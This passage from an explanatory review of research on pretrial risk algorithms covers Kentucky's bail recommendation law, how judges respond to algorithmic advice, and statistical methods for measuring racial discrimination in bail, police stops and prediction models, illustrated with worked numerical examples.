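Judges were lenient to only 16% of people with 14 points, so an extra 6.2 points is a rise of about 40%.

Some of that rise may come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. The second row helps measure this because people on both sides of that line had the same recommendation. Before the law, the gap there was 80% as large as it was afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30% to 40%.

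That range is less certain than it looks because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the 80% is a ratio of two noisy estimates. By Albright's equations, the bottom of the range would be about zero if judges had used the level in only half of cases.

Another check, which doesn't depend on the 80% figure, looked at people with a score of zero who were charged with a misdemeanour. Judges could already tell these people were low-risk, so hearing the word "low" should have made little difference. Yet Albright found that lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a starting rate of 66%. This is good evidence that the recommendation itself changed what judges did.

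Albright measured only the first bail decision, not release or misconduct, which helps explain why lenient bail rose by 15 points while release rose by four. Many people would have paid bail if the judge had required it, and judges could reconsider bail for anyone still in jail after 24 hours. If the two studies' samples were alike, only about three in ten of the extra lenient decisions would have freed someone who would otherwise have stayed in jail.

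### Who takes the blame

The recommendation affected Kentucky judges' decisions even though it only repeated a prediction they already had. Albright argues that it did so because it protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant gets into trouble.

In Albright's model, lenient bail costs the judge something only if the defendant then commits misconduct. Money bail costs the judge something only if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. (If a defendant pays and then commits misconduct, the public thinks the judge was right to be strict.) The judge demands money when

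Pr(misconduct after lenient bail) × cost of a lenient mistake > Pr(jail after money bail) × cost of jailing someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct after lenient bail and a 50% chance of being unable to pay money bail. If the judge's loss is 10 from a lenient mistake and 3 from jailing someone, the expected loss is 2 with lenient bail and 1.5 with money bail, so the judge demands money. If the legislature then recommends leniency and takes some of the blame for mistakes, the judge's loss from a lenient mistake might fall to 6. The expected loss with lenient bail would then be 1.2, and the judge would no longer demand money, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

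Albright gives some anecdotes that fit this account. Judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The Kentucky results are hard to explain if recommendations only repeat predictions, but they don't show that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, which took a little effort in a short phone call. And because "moderate" doesn't correspond to any stated probability, judges could also have inferred from the law's recommendation that moderate-risk people were safer than the label suggested.

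Recommendations have also affected decisions in sentencing and immigration detention. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that sentencing guidelines influenced judges even when the recommended sentence was miscalculated. A 2024 study by Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

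### Judges before an election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. This pattern is consistent with judges using recommendations partly to avoid blame, which would make them most reluctant to ignore advice to detain someone when they are about to face voters.

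Angelova and colleagues compared 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with 38 who weren't, using 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. The algorithm recommended detaining 20% of defendants, but judges released 67% of that group over the whole period.

The researchers conclude that more public scrutiny, at least through partisan elections, won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct result only weakly supports this, because even useful detentions might not have measurably changed it. The 17 judges heard about 870 cases per quarter. Suppose that before the election they released 57% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, instead of 67%. They would then jail 2 more of every 100 defendants. If a quarter of the additional people jailed would otherwise have committed misconduct, the misconduct rate would fall by half a percentage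 point, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance with so few cases.

Every judge in the study had the algorithm's advice, so it is possible that judges facing re-election became stricter with people who looked risky and would have done so without that advice.

### Why the simulated gains didn't appear

In the New York simulation, ranking defendants by risk more accurately than the judges did could have reduced either missed court dates or the number of people in jail. Kentucky's law, by contrast, recommended leniency in about 90% of cases, although judges had been lenient in only 32% before it. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have kept lenient decisions at about their existing level. The legislature chose the higher cut-off, though it could have used the same score with a lower one.

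Lenient decisions rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13 and hardly changed above that. A better ranking would have meant more leniency for the safest defendants and less for the riskiest. The law therefore changed how many people received lenient bail more than it changed which people did. Such a change would likely increase missed court dates and arrests somewhat, even with a perfectly accurate score.

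Judges' overrides also kept Kentucky far from the policy the legislature recommended. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges faced no oversight of how they used risk scores and no penalty for ignoring them. It described a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black.

Some of Kentucky's overrides may reflect only a stricter view of how much risk is acceptable. But overrides can also make decisions less accurate, as they did for 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

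Kentucky's judges also had a cruder tool than the one in the simulation. The New York algorithm gave each defendant an individual risk estimate, while Kentucky's judges heard one of three risk labels. Lenient decisions became less common as scores rose from 0 to 5, but stayed at about the same level from 6 to 13, where every defendant was labelled "moderate".

### What a before-and-after comparison mixes together

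House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long and covered more than bail recommendations. It also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This changed which defendants came before judges, so the release rate could change even if judges made decisions the same way as before.

Suppose police arrest 100 people, 30 of them for minor offences. Judges release 90% of those 30 and 60% of the other 70, for an overall release rate of 69%. Then police start giving half of the minor offenders citations instead of arresting them. Judges treat the remaining 85 people as before, but the release rate falls to 65%. If judges had also become more lenient, by about four points, the overall rate would have barely changed. The misconduct rate among released defendants could also rise, simply because a smaller share of them were minor offenders.

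Albright dealt with this by leaving out offences that the law moved from arrest to citation. Kentucky also revised the score's formula in March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect, and replaced the score with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. The state's release rate from 2010 to 2014 therefore covers three different scores, and any fading after mid-2013 might partly reflect the new one.

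Using high-risk cases as a comparison group removes the effect of changes that affected everyone, such as a crowded jail or a new attitude to bail, but not of changes that affected only lower-risk defendants. The legislature passed the law after a decade in which the incarcerated population grew, and judges knew the recommendation came from lawmakers. Similar advice from a software company might have had much less effect.

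### The evidence from other courts

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The two Kentucky studies and the election study, which they don't use, are further evidence for that conclusion.

The review relies heavily on the Dane County trial, where showing judges a score did not significantly change their error rates. It also draws on two reviews of observational studies, research into overrides in the mid-Atlantic city and in Virginia, and two experiments with volunteers. Its list of studies on humans working with algorithms includes Berk's 2017 study of machine-learning forecasts for a parole board.

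Taken alone, the observational studies suggest a larger effect. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 of them in 2019 and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool. If 40% of people had been incarcerated before, that would mean about 30% afterwards. The odds of reoffending were 15% lower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, which is hard to reconcile with the incarceration figure. The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution, since Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of them at serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a score are often already trying to jail fewer people, so before-and-after differences may reflect that wider effort rather than the score. The Dane County trial avoids this problem, but it was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

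Virginia's experience resembles Kentucky's. The state introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often overrode its recommendations and that its influence declined over time. In their simulation, following every recommendation would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. That estimate relies on imputed outcomes for the people in prison. The score's declining influence is some reassurance for anyone who fears that judges will increasingly defer to it.

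Volunteers in experiments didn't defer much to algorithms either. In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found the same year that advice made volunteers more accurate, but still considerably less accurate than the algorithm alone.

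## Measuring racial disparity and discrimination

Court records show how many Black and white defendants judges send to jail, but not how many in each group would have missed court if released. The jail numbers are enough to establish a disparity, which is a difference in how often two groups receive a decision. Showing discrimination usually also requires the missing outcomes, because discrimination means that people who were alike in the way that matters got different decisions. Without those outcomes, it is hard to judge whether officials or algorithms are fair or accurate.

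### Who would be in jail

New York judges released about 81% of white defendants, 75% of Hispanic defendants and 69% of Black defendants in the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues used to compare judges. Some critics expected algorithms to widen such gaps. The law professor Bernard Harcourt, whom the study quotes, predicted in 2010 that risk assessment would "significantly aggravate" racial disparities in criminal justice.

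The New York algorithm was not given race, but a criminal record can be correlated with race. The researchers therefore worked out who would be in jail if the algorithm released as many people as the judges did. They also tried three versions with limits on how many people they could jail from each group.

| Who decides | Black share of jail | Hispanic share of jail | Black or Hispanic | Fall in failures to appear |
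|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% | |
| Plain algorithm | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% | 24.7% |
| Algorithm that matches the judges' racial make-up | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% | 24.6% |
| Algorithm with the same release rate for every group | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% | 23.0% |
| Algorithm that keeps each share at or below both the judges' figure and the group's share of defendants | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 22.7% |

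The plain algorithm would jail about three more Black or Hispanic people for every 1,000 defendants, and three fewer people from other groups. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this difference very small given the sampling variability in their test data. They write in their abstract that an algorithm could reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail while also reducing crime, but only the last two versions in the table do both.

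Requiring equal release rates leads to only about two more missed court dates per 1,000 defendants than the plain algorithm. But the jail population is the same size in every row, so jailing fewer Black defendants means jailing more people from other groups. Compared with the judges' decisions, the algorithm with equal release rates lowers the number of Black people in jail from 151 to 129 per 1,000 defendants and raises the number who are neither Black nor Hispanic from 29 to 48.

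Counting the people each rule would detain gives the racial make-up of the jail without imputing any outcomes. Estimating the fall in failures does require imputation, which could be wrong by different amounts for different groups if judges read unrecorded cues better in defendants from some groups than from others.

The table also can't show which version is fairest. If two groups differ in average risk, a court can equalise their release rates only by jailing some people from one group who are safer than people it releases from the other. Researchers need to compare defendants who would behave the same way if released to decide whether a release gap is unfair.

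### Comparing defendants who would behave alike

Arnold and colleagues asked whether New York judges treated Black and white defendants differently when both would commit misconduct if released, or when neither would. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have committed misconduct, but the method requires only the average misconduct risk of each racial group.

The numbers below are invented.

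| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released, no misconduct | 680 | 560 |
| Released, misconduct | 120 | 150 |
| Jailed | 200 | 290 |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released | 200 | 300 |

The court file contains every row except the last, which Arnold and colleagues estimate from differences between judges, extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone. The release rates can then be calculated. Judges released 680 of the 800 white defendants who would not commit misconduct (85%) and 560 of the 700 Black defendants who would not (80%). Among defendants who would commit misconduct, judges released 60% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants.

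The release gap is therefore 5 percentage points for the 1,500 defendants who would not commit misconduct and 10 points for the 500 who would, an average of 6.25 points. The overall release gap is 9 points (80% against 71%). About 70% of that overall gap comes from differences in how judges treat defendants who would behave alike, and the rest arises because more of the Black defendants in this example would commit misconduct.

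In the New York data, Arnold and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the release gap between white and Black defendants to this kind of unequal treatment.

The estimate of unequal treatment depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about missing outcomes. If an analyst of the invented court imputed each jailed person's behaviour from released people of the same race, release would appear unrelated to behaviour within each group, and the whole 9-point gap would count as unequal treatment. If the analyst instead assumed that everyone in jail would have committed misconduct if released, only about a seventh of the gap would count, even though the court file is the same.

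The two-thirds figure therefore depends on the extrapolation across judges and on whether those judges saw similar defendants. Rambachan found a small imbalance in how young Black defendants were assigned to New York judges, so the figure may not be exact, but the imbalance doesn't suggest that the whole gap reflects risk.

### What the two-thirds includes

The 2020 working paper by Arnold and colleagues attributes the two-thirds to "racial discrimination", while the published article uses the term "disparate impact", which makes it clearer that the estimate doesn't require judges to be prejudiced. In an interview, Arnold and colleagues explain that their measure includes direct discrimination, based on race itself, and indirect discrimination, through characteristics that seem neutral. For example, a judge might jail people who have no telephone. If Black defendants are less likely to have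 one, and having one does little to predict whether a person will return to court, the practice would add to the measured disparity even if the judge never considered race.

The researchers also find evidence of two more specific causes: racial bias, such as holding Black defendants to a stricter standard, and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk. Even a judge who did this accurately and held everyone to the same standard could jail more Black than white defendants who would have come back to court. Tests that compare only the outcomes of released defendants can miss statistical discrimination.

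One can reasonably object to calling the whole measured disparity discrimination. Even a judge who used all the evidence perfectly and ignored race would make mistakes, because judges can't see the future. If one group has a higher average risk, its safe members will tend to look riskier on paper, and this judge will jail more of them by mistake. The resulting disparity would still count toward the total, so the total is a good measure of how the burden of mistakes falls on each group but weaker evidence of what any judge intended.

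### Building an algorithm without the disparity

Algorithms can make the same kind of mistake. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace this to inputs that differ by race, on average, among people who would behave the same way. Suppose that, among defendants who would return to court, Black defendants average four past arrests and white defendants three. An algorithm that treats each arrest as a sign of risk will then rate the Black defendants as riskier on average, even if race isn't one of its inputs.

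Such a disparity is harder to measure for an algorithm than for a judge, because the algorithm may want to release people whose outcomes are missing. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, show that the missing information comes down to four numbers, two for each racial group. For the defendants in one group who would stay out of trouble (*Y* = 0), the share that the algorithm would release (*R* = 0) is

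Pr(*R* = 0 | *Y* = 0) = Pr(*R* = 0) + *C* / Pr(*Y* = 0)

The first term on the right is a count of the algorithm's recommendations. The unknowns are the share of the group who would stay out of trouble, Pr(*Y* = 0), and *C*, the covariance between that behaviour and the algorithm's recommendation to release. *C* is zero if the recommendations are unrelated to behaviour, and larger the better they predict it. Both can be estimated from the assignment of cases to judges.

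The 2025 study then removes the disparity by measuring how much the inputs differ between Black and white defendants who would behave alike, and taking out that difference before the algorithm uses the inputs. In the example, the extra past arrest would no longer count against Black defendants. The resulting algorithms eliminated the measured disparity in New York and predicted more accurately. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, so it doesn't show that removing a disparity improves accuracy in general.

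### The hit-rate test

For street stops, the economist Gary Becker's outcome test can compare hit rates, or how often officers find weapons on the people they frisk. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it uses only people who were frisked. Under the test's reasoning, officers who require the same amount of evidence for everyone should find weapons equally often on Black and white people. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers frisk its members on weaker evidence.

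The weakness of this test is that a standard of evidence determines the least suspicious person an officer will frisk, while the hit rate is an average over everyone frisked. Two groups can therefore have different hit rates under the same standard, which researchers call the problem of infra-marginality.

Suppose officers can tell exactly how likely each person is to have a weapon, and frisk anyone whose chance is at least 5%, regardless of race.

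| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a weapon | 700 | 800 |
| 10% chance | 150 | 150 |
| 40% chance | 150 | 50 |
| Frisked | 300 | 200 |
| Weapons found | 75 | 35 |
| Hit rate | 25% | 17.5% |

The hit rate is lower for Black pedestrians, so the test suggests discrimination against them, even though the officers applied the same standard to both groups. The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose officers discriminate against Black people by frisking them when their chance of carrying a weapon is at least 5%, but frisking white people only when it is at least 10%. If all the white people they frisk have a 10% chance, and the Black people they frisk are evenly split between 5% and 40%, the hit rates are 10% for white people and 22.5% for Black people. The test would then suggest discrimination against white people.

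### Inferring the standard itself

The threshold test tries to estimate the standard officers apply to each group. It assumes that each person has some probability *P* of carrying a weapon, and that an officer frisks the person if *P* is above a threshold *t*, which can vary by race and precinct. Then

frisk rate = Pr(*P* > *t*)

hit rate = average of *P* among people with *P* > *t*

The records give both rates for each racial group in each precinct, but two rates are too few to determine three unknowns, which are the threshold and the two parameters of the curve that describes the spread of *P*. The test therefore assumes that the curves belong to a particular family and that each one combines a part that depends on race with a part that depends on the precinct. It then fits all the precincts together.

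Pierson and colleagues applied the test to New York's stop records, using a family of curves that cut the computing time for frisks from nearly two hours to under a minute. Within precincts, the estimated thresholds were consistently lower for Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white pedestrians, which means officers frisked them on less evidence. The result held when the researchers split the stops by year, time of day, age or sex. When they replaced race with the day of the week, which shouldn't affect officers' standards much, the thresholds were nearly equal across days.

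The researchers extended the test to the decision to stop someone by assuming that officers were equally likely to meet anyone who lived in a precinct. They took each precinct's racial make-up from the 2010 census. For about 723,000 stops on suspicion of a weapon, the estimated threshold was around 6% for white people, 2% for Hispanic people and 1% for Black people.

Residents are a poor guide to who is on the street in a business district, so Pierson and colleagues halved and doubled the assumed share of white people. The threshold stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white people and between 0.8% and 1.2% for Black people. The results were stable partly because changing the assumed share didn't affect the recorded hit rates, which were much higher for white people.

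The evidence still depends on the assumed curves. Jung and colleagues, whose study of New York frisks takes a different approach, point out that the data alone can't determine the thresholds. Another family of curves might change the 1% estimate considerably, but a sixfold difference between Black and white people would be hard to attribute to that choice alone.

### Combining two imperfect tests

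*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* offers a simpler solution that needs only each group's frisk or search rate and its hit rate. If officers search one group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, the test indicates that they hold that group to a lower standard of evidence. If the group searched more often also has the higher hit rate, the result is inconclusive.

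The combined test works because, under a common standard, a group that tends to carry more contraband should have both a higher search rate and a higher hit rate. A higher search rate with a lower hit rate doesn't fit that explanation. In the earlier table, officers frisked white people more often and had a higher hit rate with them, so the test is inconclusive, as it should be when the standard is the same.

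The paper proves that a conclusive result is correct under an assumption about how risk differs between the groups. Among people with the same chance of carrying contraband, the share who belong to a given group must either never fall or never rise as that chance increases.

An example from Pierson and colleagues, with group sizes added, shows what happens when the assumption fails. Of 1,000 white pedestrians, 100 have a 75% chance of carrying a weapon. Of 1,000 Black pedestrians, 200 have a 50% chance. Everyone else has a 1% chance, and officers frisk anyone whose chance is above 10%. They therefore frisk 10% of white people, with a hit rate of 75%, and 20% of Black people, with a hit rate of 50%. The combined test wrongly finds discrimination. The assumption fails because the Black share of people rises from about 47% at the lowest level of risk to 100% at the middle level, then falls to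 zero at the highest.

The assumption held approximately in data on online loans, bar exams, defendants' COMPAS scores and police stops, although the risks in those datasets are estimates based partly on selected outcomes. In simulations based on the same data, the test was nearly always right when it gave a result.

The paper then applies the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. The test suggests discrimination in searches against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and it is inconclusive for nearly all the others. The hit-rate test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people. An agency with an inconclusive result may still be discriminating, and the test doesn't measure how large the discrimination is.

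### Adjusting for risk and nothing else

New York's frisk records contain enough detail to directly compare people with the same estimated risk. Jung and colleagues did this for the 2.2 million stops described earlier, using a method called risk-adjusted regression. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked (the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people.

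The usual next step is a regression that controls for everything on the stop form, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2. But controlling for everything can hide unfair treatment, a problem known as included-variable bias. Officers often ticked "furtive movements", which is correlated with race but predicts weapons poorly. If officers frisk people for this reason, a regression that controls for it removes the resulting racial gap from the estimate, even though these frisks do little to find weapons.

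Jung and colleagues therefore control only for the estimated chance of a weapon. Their method has three steps.

1. Train a model on people whom officers frisked in 2008 and 2009, using all the recorded features, including race, to predict whether a frisk would find a weapon.
2. Use the model to estimate the risk of everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, then compare how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated risk.
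3. Check how much the comparison could change if officers saw something important that the form doesn't record.

The model estimated that 2.7% of the white people stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. At equal estimated risk, the odds of a frisk were about 2.0 times as high for Black people and 1.9 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. These ratios are larger than the raw ones because officers frisked white people less often even though the white people they stopped were more likely to be armed.

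The researchers also controlled for the precinct and type of location, since a department might frisk more readily in high-crime neighbourhoods. The ratio stayed at about 2.0 for Black people and fell to 1.6 for Hispanic people.

The second step imputes risk for people whom officers didn't frisk. If those people gave reassuring answers that weren't recorded on the form, the model overstates their risk. To test how much such omissions matter, the third step allows for a hidden trait that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could be more common in one racial group than another. Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked at equal risk.

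The researchers tested whether tripling the odds was a severe enough assumption by deleting 20 of the form's reasons for suspicion from synthetic data. The method's range still contained the true disparity. This supports the assumption, but Jung, Feller and colleagues had found that a similar check, applied to bail, often missed the true value. A hidden trait that differs greatly from the reasons on the form could also have a larger effect.

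None of this shows that officers meant to discriminate. Jung and colleagues built synthetic data in which race played no direct part in frisk decisions, but the risk-adjusted odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. The disparity came entirely from frisking people for reasons that predict weapons poorly. In the real data, too, officers seem to have responded only weakly to risk, since they frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people.

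Comparisons between Black and Hispanic people are less clear-cut. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people when the risk was low, but less often when it was high. Whether one group is worse off overall therefore depends on how the analyst averages over levels of risk.

### Fair among the people police stopped

A developer who knows about such disparities might adjust a model to make its error rates equal across racial groups. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* shows that this adjustment can fail if it uses data only on people police chose to stop.

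Suppose two neighbourhood groups, A and B, each have 1,000 innocent residents, whose suspicion scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Police stop the innocent residents who score above 80 in group A and above 40 in group B. The developer picks a cut-off for each group so that the model wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people in that group's stop records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people police stopped | 200 | 600 |
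| Cut-off that flags 10% of them | 98 | 94 |
| Innocent residents flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Share of all innocent residents | 2% | 6% |

The model looks fair in the stop records, but among all residents it flags three times as many innocent people in group B as in the other group. Police stopped many people in group B who did not look suspicious, so the developer had to set a low cut-off for them to reach 10%. The paper calls the remaining gap residual unfairness.

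It proves that this happens when police give one group more benefit of the doubt, meaning that, compared with innocent residents of their own group, the innocent people they stop from that group look more suspicious than those they stop from the other group. The difference must hold over the range of scores where the cut-offs fall.

The paper also gives an example with New York's weapon stops. Goel and colleagues had used their model to cancel stops that officers were about to make, but here the model would choose whom to stop. After adjustment, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every group in the stop records. When the researchers reweighted the records to match each precinct's racial make-up, the estimate stayed at 11% for non-Hispanic white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment, which equalised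 both kinds of error in the stop records, reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

The reweighting behind those percentages assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, residents in general would give police the same reasons for suspicion as the people police stopped. Most residents don't walk around with a suspicious object or bulge, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The invented example is more convincing as an explanation of the mechanism than the New York figures are as a measure of its size.

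### When biased selection favours the other group

Rambachan and the economist Jonathan Roth argue that biased selection can have the opposite effect. If police search one group on weaker evidence, they search more innocent people from that group. A model trained on the results may then predict that the group is less likely to carry contraband.

For example, take 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people with identical recorded features. In each group, 100 people show a cue that only the officer sees, and 30% of them are armed, compared with 2% of the other 900. Officers frisk white people only if they show the cue, so their hit rate is 30%. They frisk every Black person with the cue and another 300 without it, and find 36 weapons in 400 frisks, a hit rate of 9%. The two groups are equally likely to be armed, but a model that is trained on these frisks and can distinguish the groups will rate the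 Black group as much safer. If the model then decides whom to frisk, it will favour the Black group, which officers treated more harshly.

The same can happen in bail. If judges jail Black defendants at the slightest sign of danger, the Black defendants they release will be unusually safe, and a model trained on released people will underestimate the risk of Black defendants in general.

The two arguments start from different assumptions. In the residual unfairness paper, police choose people using recorded features, so the scores can be correct for everyone, and the harm comes from choosing cut-offs based on the wrong population. In Rambachan and Roth's argument, officers use information that isn't in the records, which makes the scores wrong. Their argument also requires that the model can tell the groups apart, through race or something correlated with it such as the precinct, and that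 it learns from what searches found.

If the model instead learns to predict whom officers search, it will copy their bias. A real dataset could have both problems, with scores that favour one group and cut-offs that harm it, so knowing that the police were biased isn't enough to predict which group a model will favour. If the model is used only to cancel stops, its scores need to be accurate only for the people whom officers stop. They may be accurate for the Black people in that group even if they understate the risk of Black residents in general.

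### Equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Even with reliable data, accuracy doesn't determine how a model treats each racial group. Suppose two models each wrongly recommend jailing 30 people in a sample of 100 Black and 100 white defendants. For the first model, 20 of those people are Black and 10 are white, while for the second, 15 are Black and 15 are white. If the models are otherwise alike, a court loses no accuracy by choosing the second.

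When many different models are similarly accurate, statisticians call it the Rashomon effect. A sign of it appeared in New York, where boosted trees and a logistic regression largely disagreed about which defendants were in the riskiest 1%.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, developed a way to search these models. The user decides how much accuracy to give up relative to an existing tool, such as 1% or nothing. The method then finds the smallest and largest racial disparities that any model of the chosen type can have within that limit. The disparity might be the difference in average scores between two groups, or the same difference only among people who would not reoffend.

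Coston and colleagues used the method to audit COMPAS and found that COMPAS produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any of the similarly accurate models in their search. Given this result, an agency would have trouble arguing that accurate prediction requires disparities this large.

The search can also handle missing outcomes, but only by assuming that the recorded features include everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome. If judges also respond to unrecorded signs of danger, two models that appear equally accurate among released defendants may not be equally accurate among all defendants, and the model that appears to have the smallest disparity could have a larger one.

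### If the person had been of another race

Most of this research is about what would happen if an official made a different decision about the same person. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) instead consider a change of race, and call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another racial group.

In their definition, *A* is the person's actual group, *a*, and *a*′ is any other group. *U* stands for background factors that race doesn't influence. A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible value *y*,

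Pr(*Ŷ* = *y* if *A* were *a* | *X*, *A* = *a*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = *y* if *A* were *a*′ | *X*, *A* = *a*)

To check this, an analyst estimates the person's *U* from their record, changes their race in a causal model, updates every feature that depends on race, and recomputes the prediction. Leaving race out of the algorithm isn't enough. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars would overcharge that group even without asking about race.

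They illustrate the idea with records of 38,609 men whom New York police stopped in 2014. Their model assumes that race and a single hidden factor, which they label "criminality", influence whether officers frisk, search, use force against or arrest someone. It also assumes that this factor is unrelated to race. Police arrested 5,659 of the men. According to the model, they would have arrested 3,722 if all the men had been white and 6,439 if all had been Black Hispanic.

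These numbers reflect the model more than police behavior. The model doesn't allow the hidden factor to differ between racial groups, so it attributes every average difference in arrests to race. Kusner and colleagues say the model has no solid theoretical basis and is only an illustration. They also analyze only men whom police had already stopped, so differences in how officers chose whom to stop could affect the result.

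A deeper difficulty is defining what it would mean to change someone's race while leaving the person otherwise the same. Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, made the question more concrete by studying drivers whom police recorded as white in one traffic stop and Hispanic in another. The researchers identified 54,170 such drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas, who were stopped 157,755 times in total.

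Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they perceived the driver as Hispanic. That is a large difference, since they searched these drivers in only 1.7% of stops. The difference remained similar after controlling for the place, time and officer.

This comparison doesn't require data on outcomes, and it controls for every difference between drivers that stays fixed over time, but not for everything that changes between stops, such as a driver's behavior. Officers might also record a driver as Hispanic after deciding to search them, which Gera and Pierson consider less likely but also a worrying kind of bias. The result applies only to drivers whose recorded race varies, and it concerns how officers respond to perceived race, not whether risk justifies their searches.

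### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Most of these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. That is fairly safe for a frisk, since the officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. It is less safe for a new arrest, which depends on what the person did and on whether police were there to notice.

Kusner and colleagues describe a city that uses arrest records to estimate crime in each neighbourhood. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, and because housing is segregated, patrols are also related to race. A resident with no arrest may have committed a crime without being caught. An algorithm trained on these records could send even more police to the same places.

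Suppose judges release 1,000 people on bail from each of two groups, and 200 in each group commit a new offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and 30% in the second, so the arrest rates are 10% and 6%. An algorithm that predicts each group's arrest rate correctly will rate the first group as much riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking its scores against arrest records won't reveal this error. Imputing the missing outcomes of jailed defendants won't correct it either, because the imputed outcomes would also be arrests.

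Equalising errors between the groups would not solve this problem either. Among the people with no recorded offence, 100 in the first group and 140 in the second did commit one. Giving people with no recorded offence the same chance of release in both groups would treat them all as equally innocent.

Biased arrests can also make judges look fairer than they are. If Black and white defendants were equally likely to offend but police were more likely to catch Black offenders, Arnold and colleagues' method, applied to arrests, would estimate a higher risk for Black defendants. It would then attribute part of the gap in release rates to that difference, even though both groups offended at the same rate.

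The New York bail algorithm predicted missed court dates, which are less exposed to this problem because the court, rather than the police, records them. In the 40-county study, the algorithm also learned from new arrests, so differences in policing could have affected both its predictions and the measure of its success.

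## What the predicted outcome leaves out

A rule that prevents more missed court dates than judges do could still be worse overall, if it does badly on other things that judges rightly care about, such as violence or the harm that jail does. Ignoring those other goals is omitted payoff bias. In symbols, a court might add up the cost of its decisions as

total cost = *a* × missed court dates + *b* × new crimes + *c* × harm done by detention + …

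where *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights it gives to each. An algorithm trained on missed court dates lowers the first term. Its effect on the total depends on the other terms, and on weights that people disagree about.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because judges making bail decisions have few goals beyond the predicted outcome. A sentencing judge considers whether the person will reoffend, but also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. An algorithm that predicted reoffending perfectly might therefore still hand out worse sentences. Kleinberg and colleagues raise the same objection to older research that compared formulas with experts in fields such as hiring, where employers want more from a candidate than the single result the formula predicted.

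### Checking the other crimes

New York judges may also try to keep violent people in jail. If the people most likely to skip court were mostly harmless, an algorithm could jail them, release violent people instead and still look better than the judges on missed court dates.

Defendants at higher risk of missing court also tend to be at higher risk of rearrest. Of the released defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1% for missing court, police arrested 62.7% again before their cases ended, compared with 25.8% of all released defendants. For murder, rape or robbery, police arrested 4.8% of the riskiest group and 1.9% of all released defendants. In the re-ranking simulation, each outcome changed as follows at the judges' release rate.

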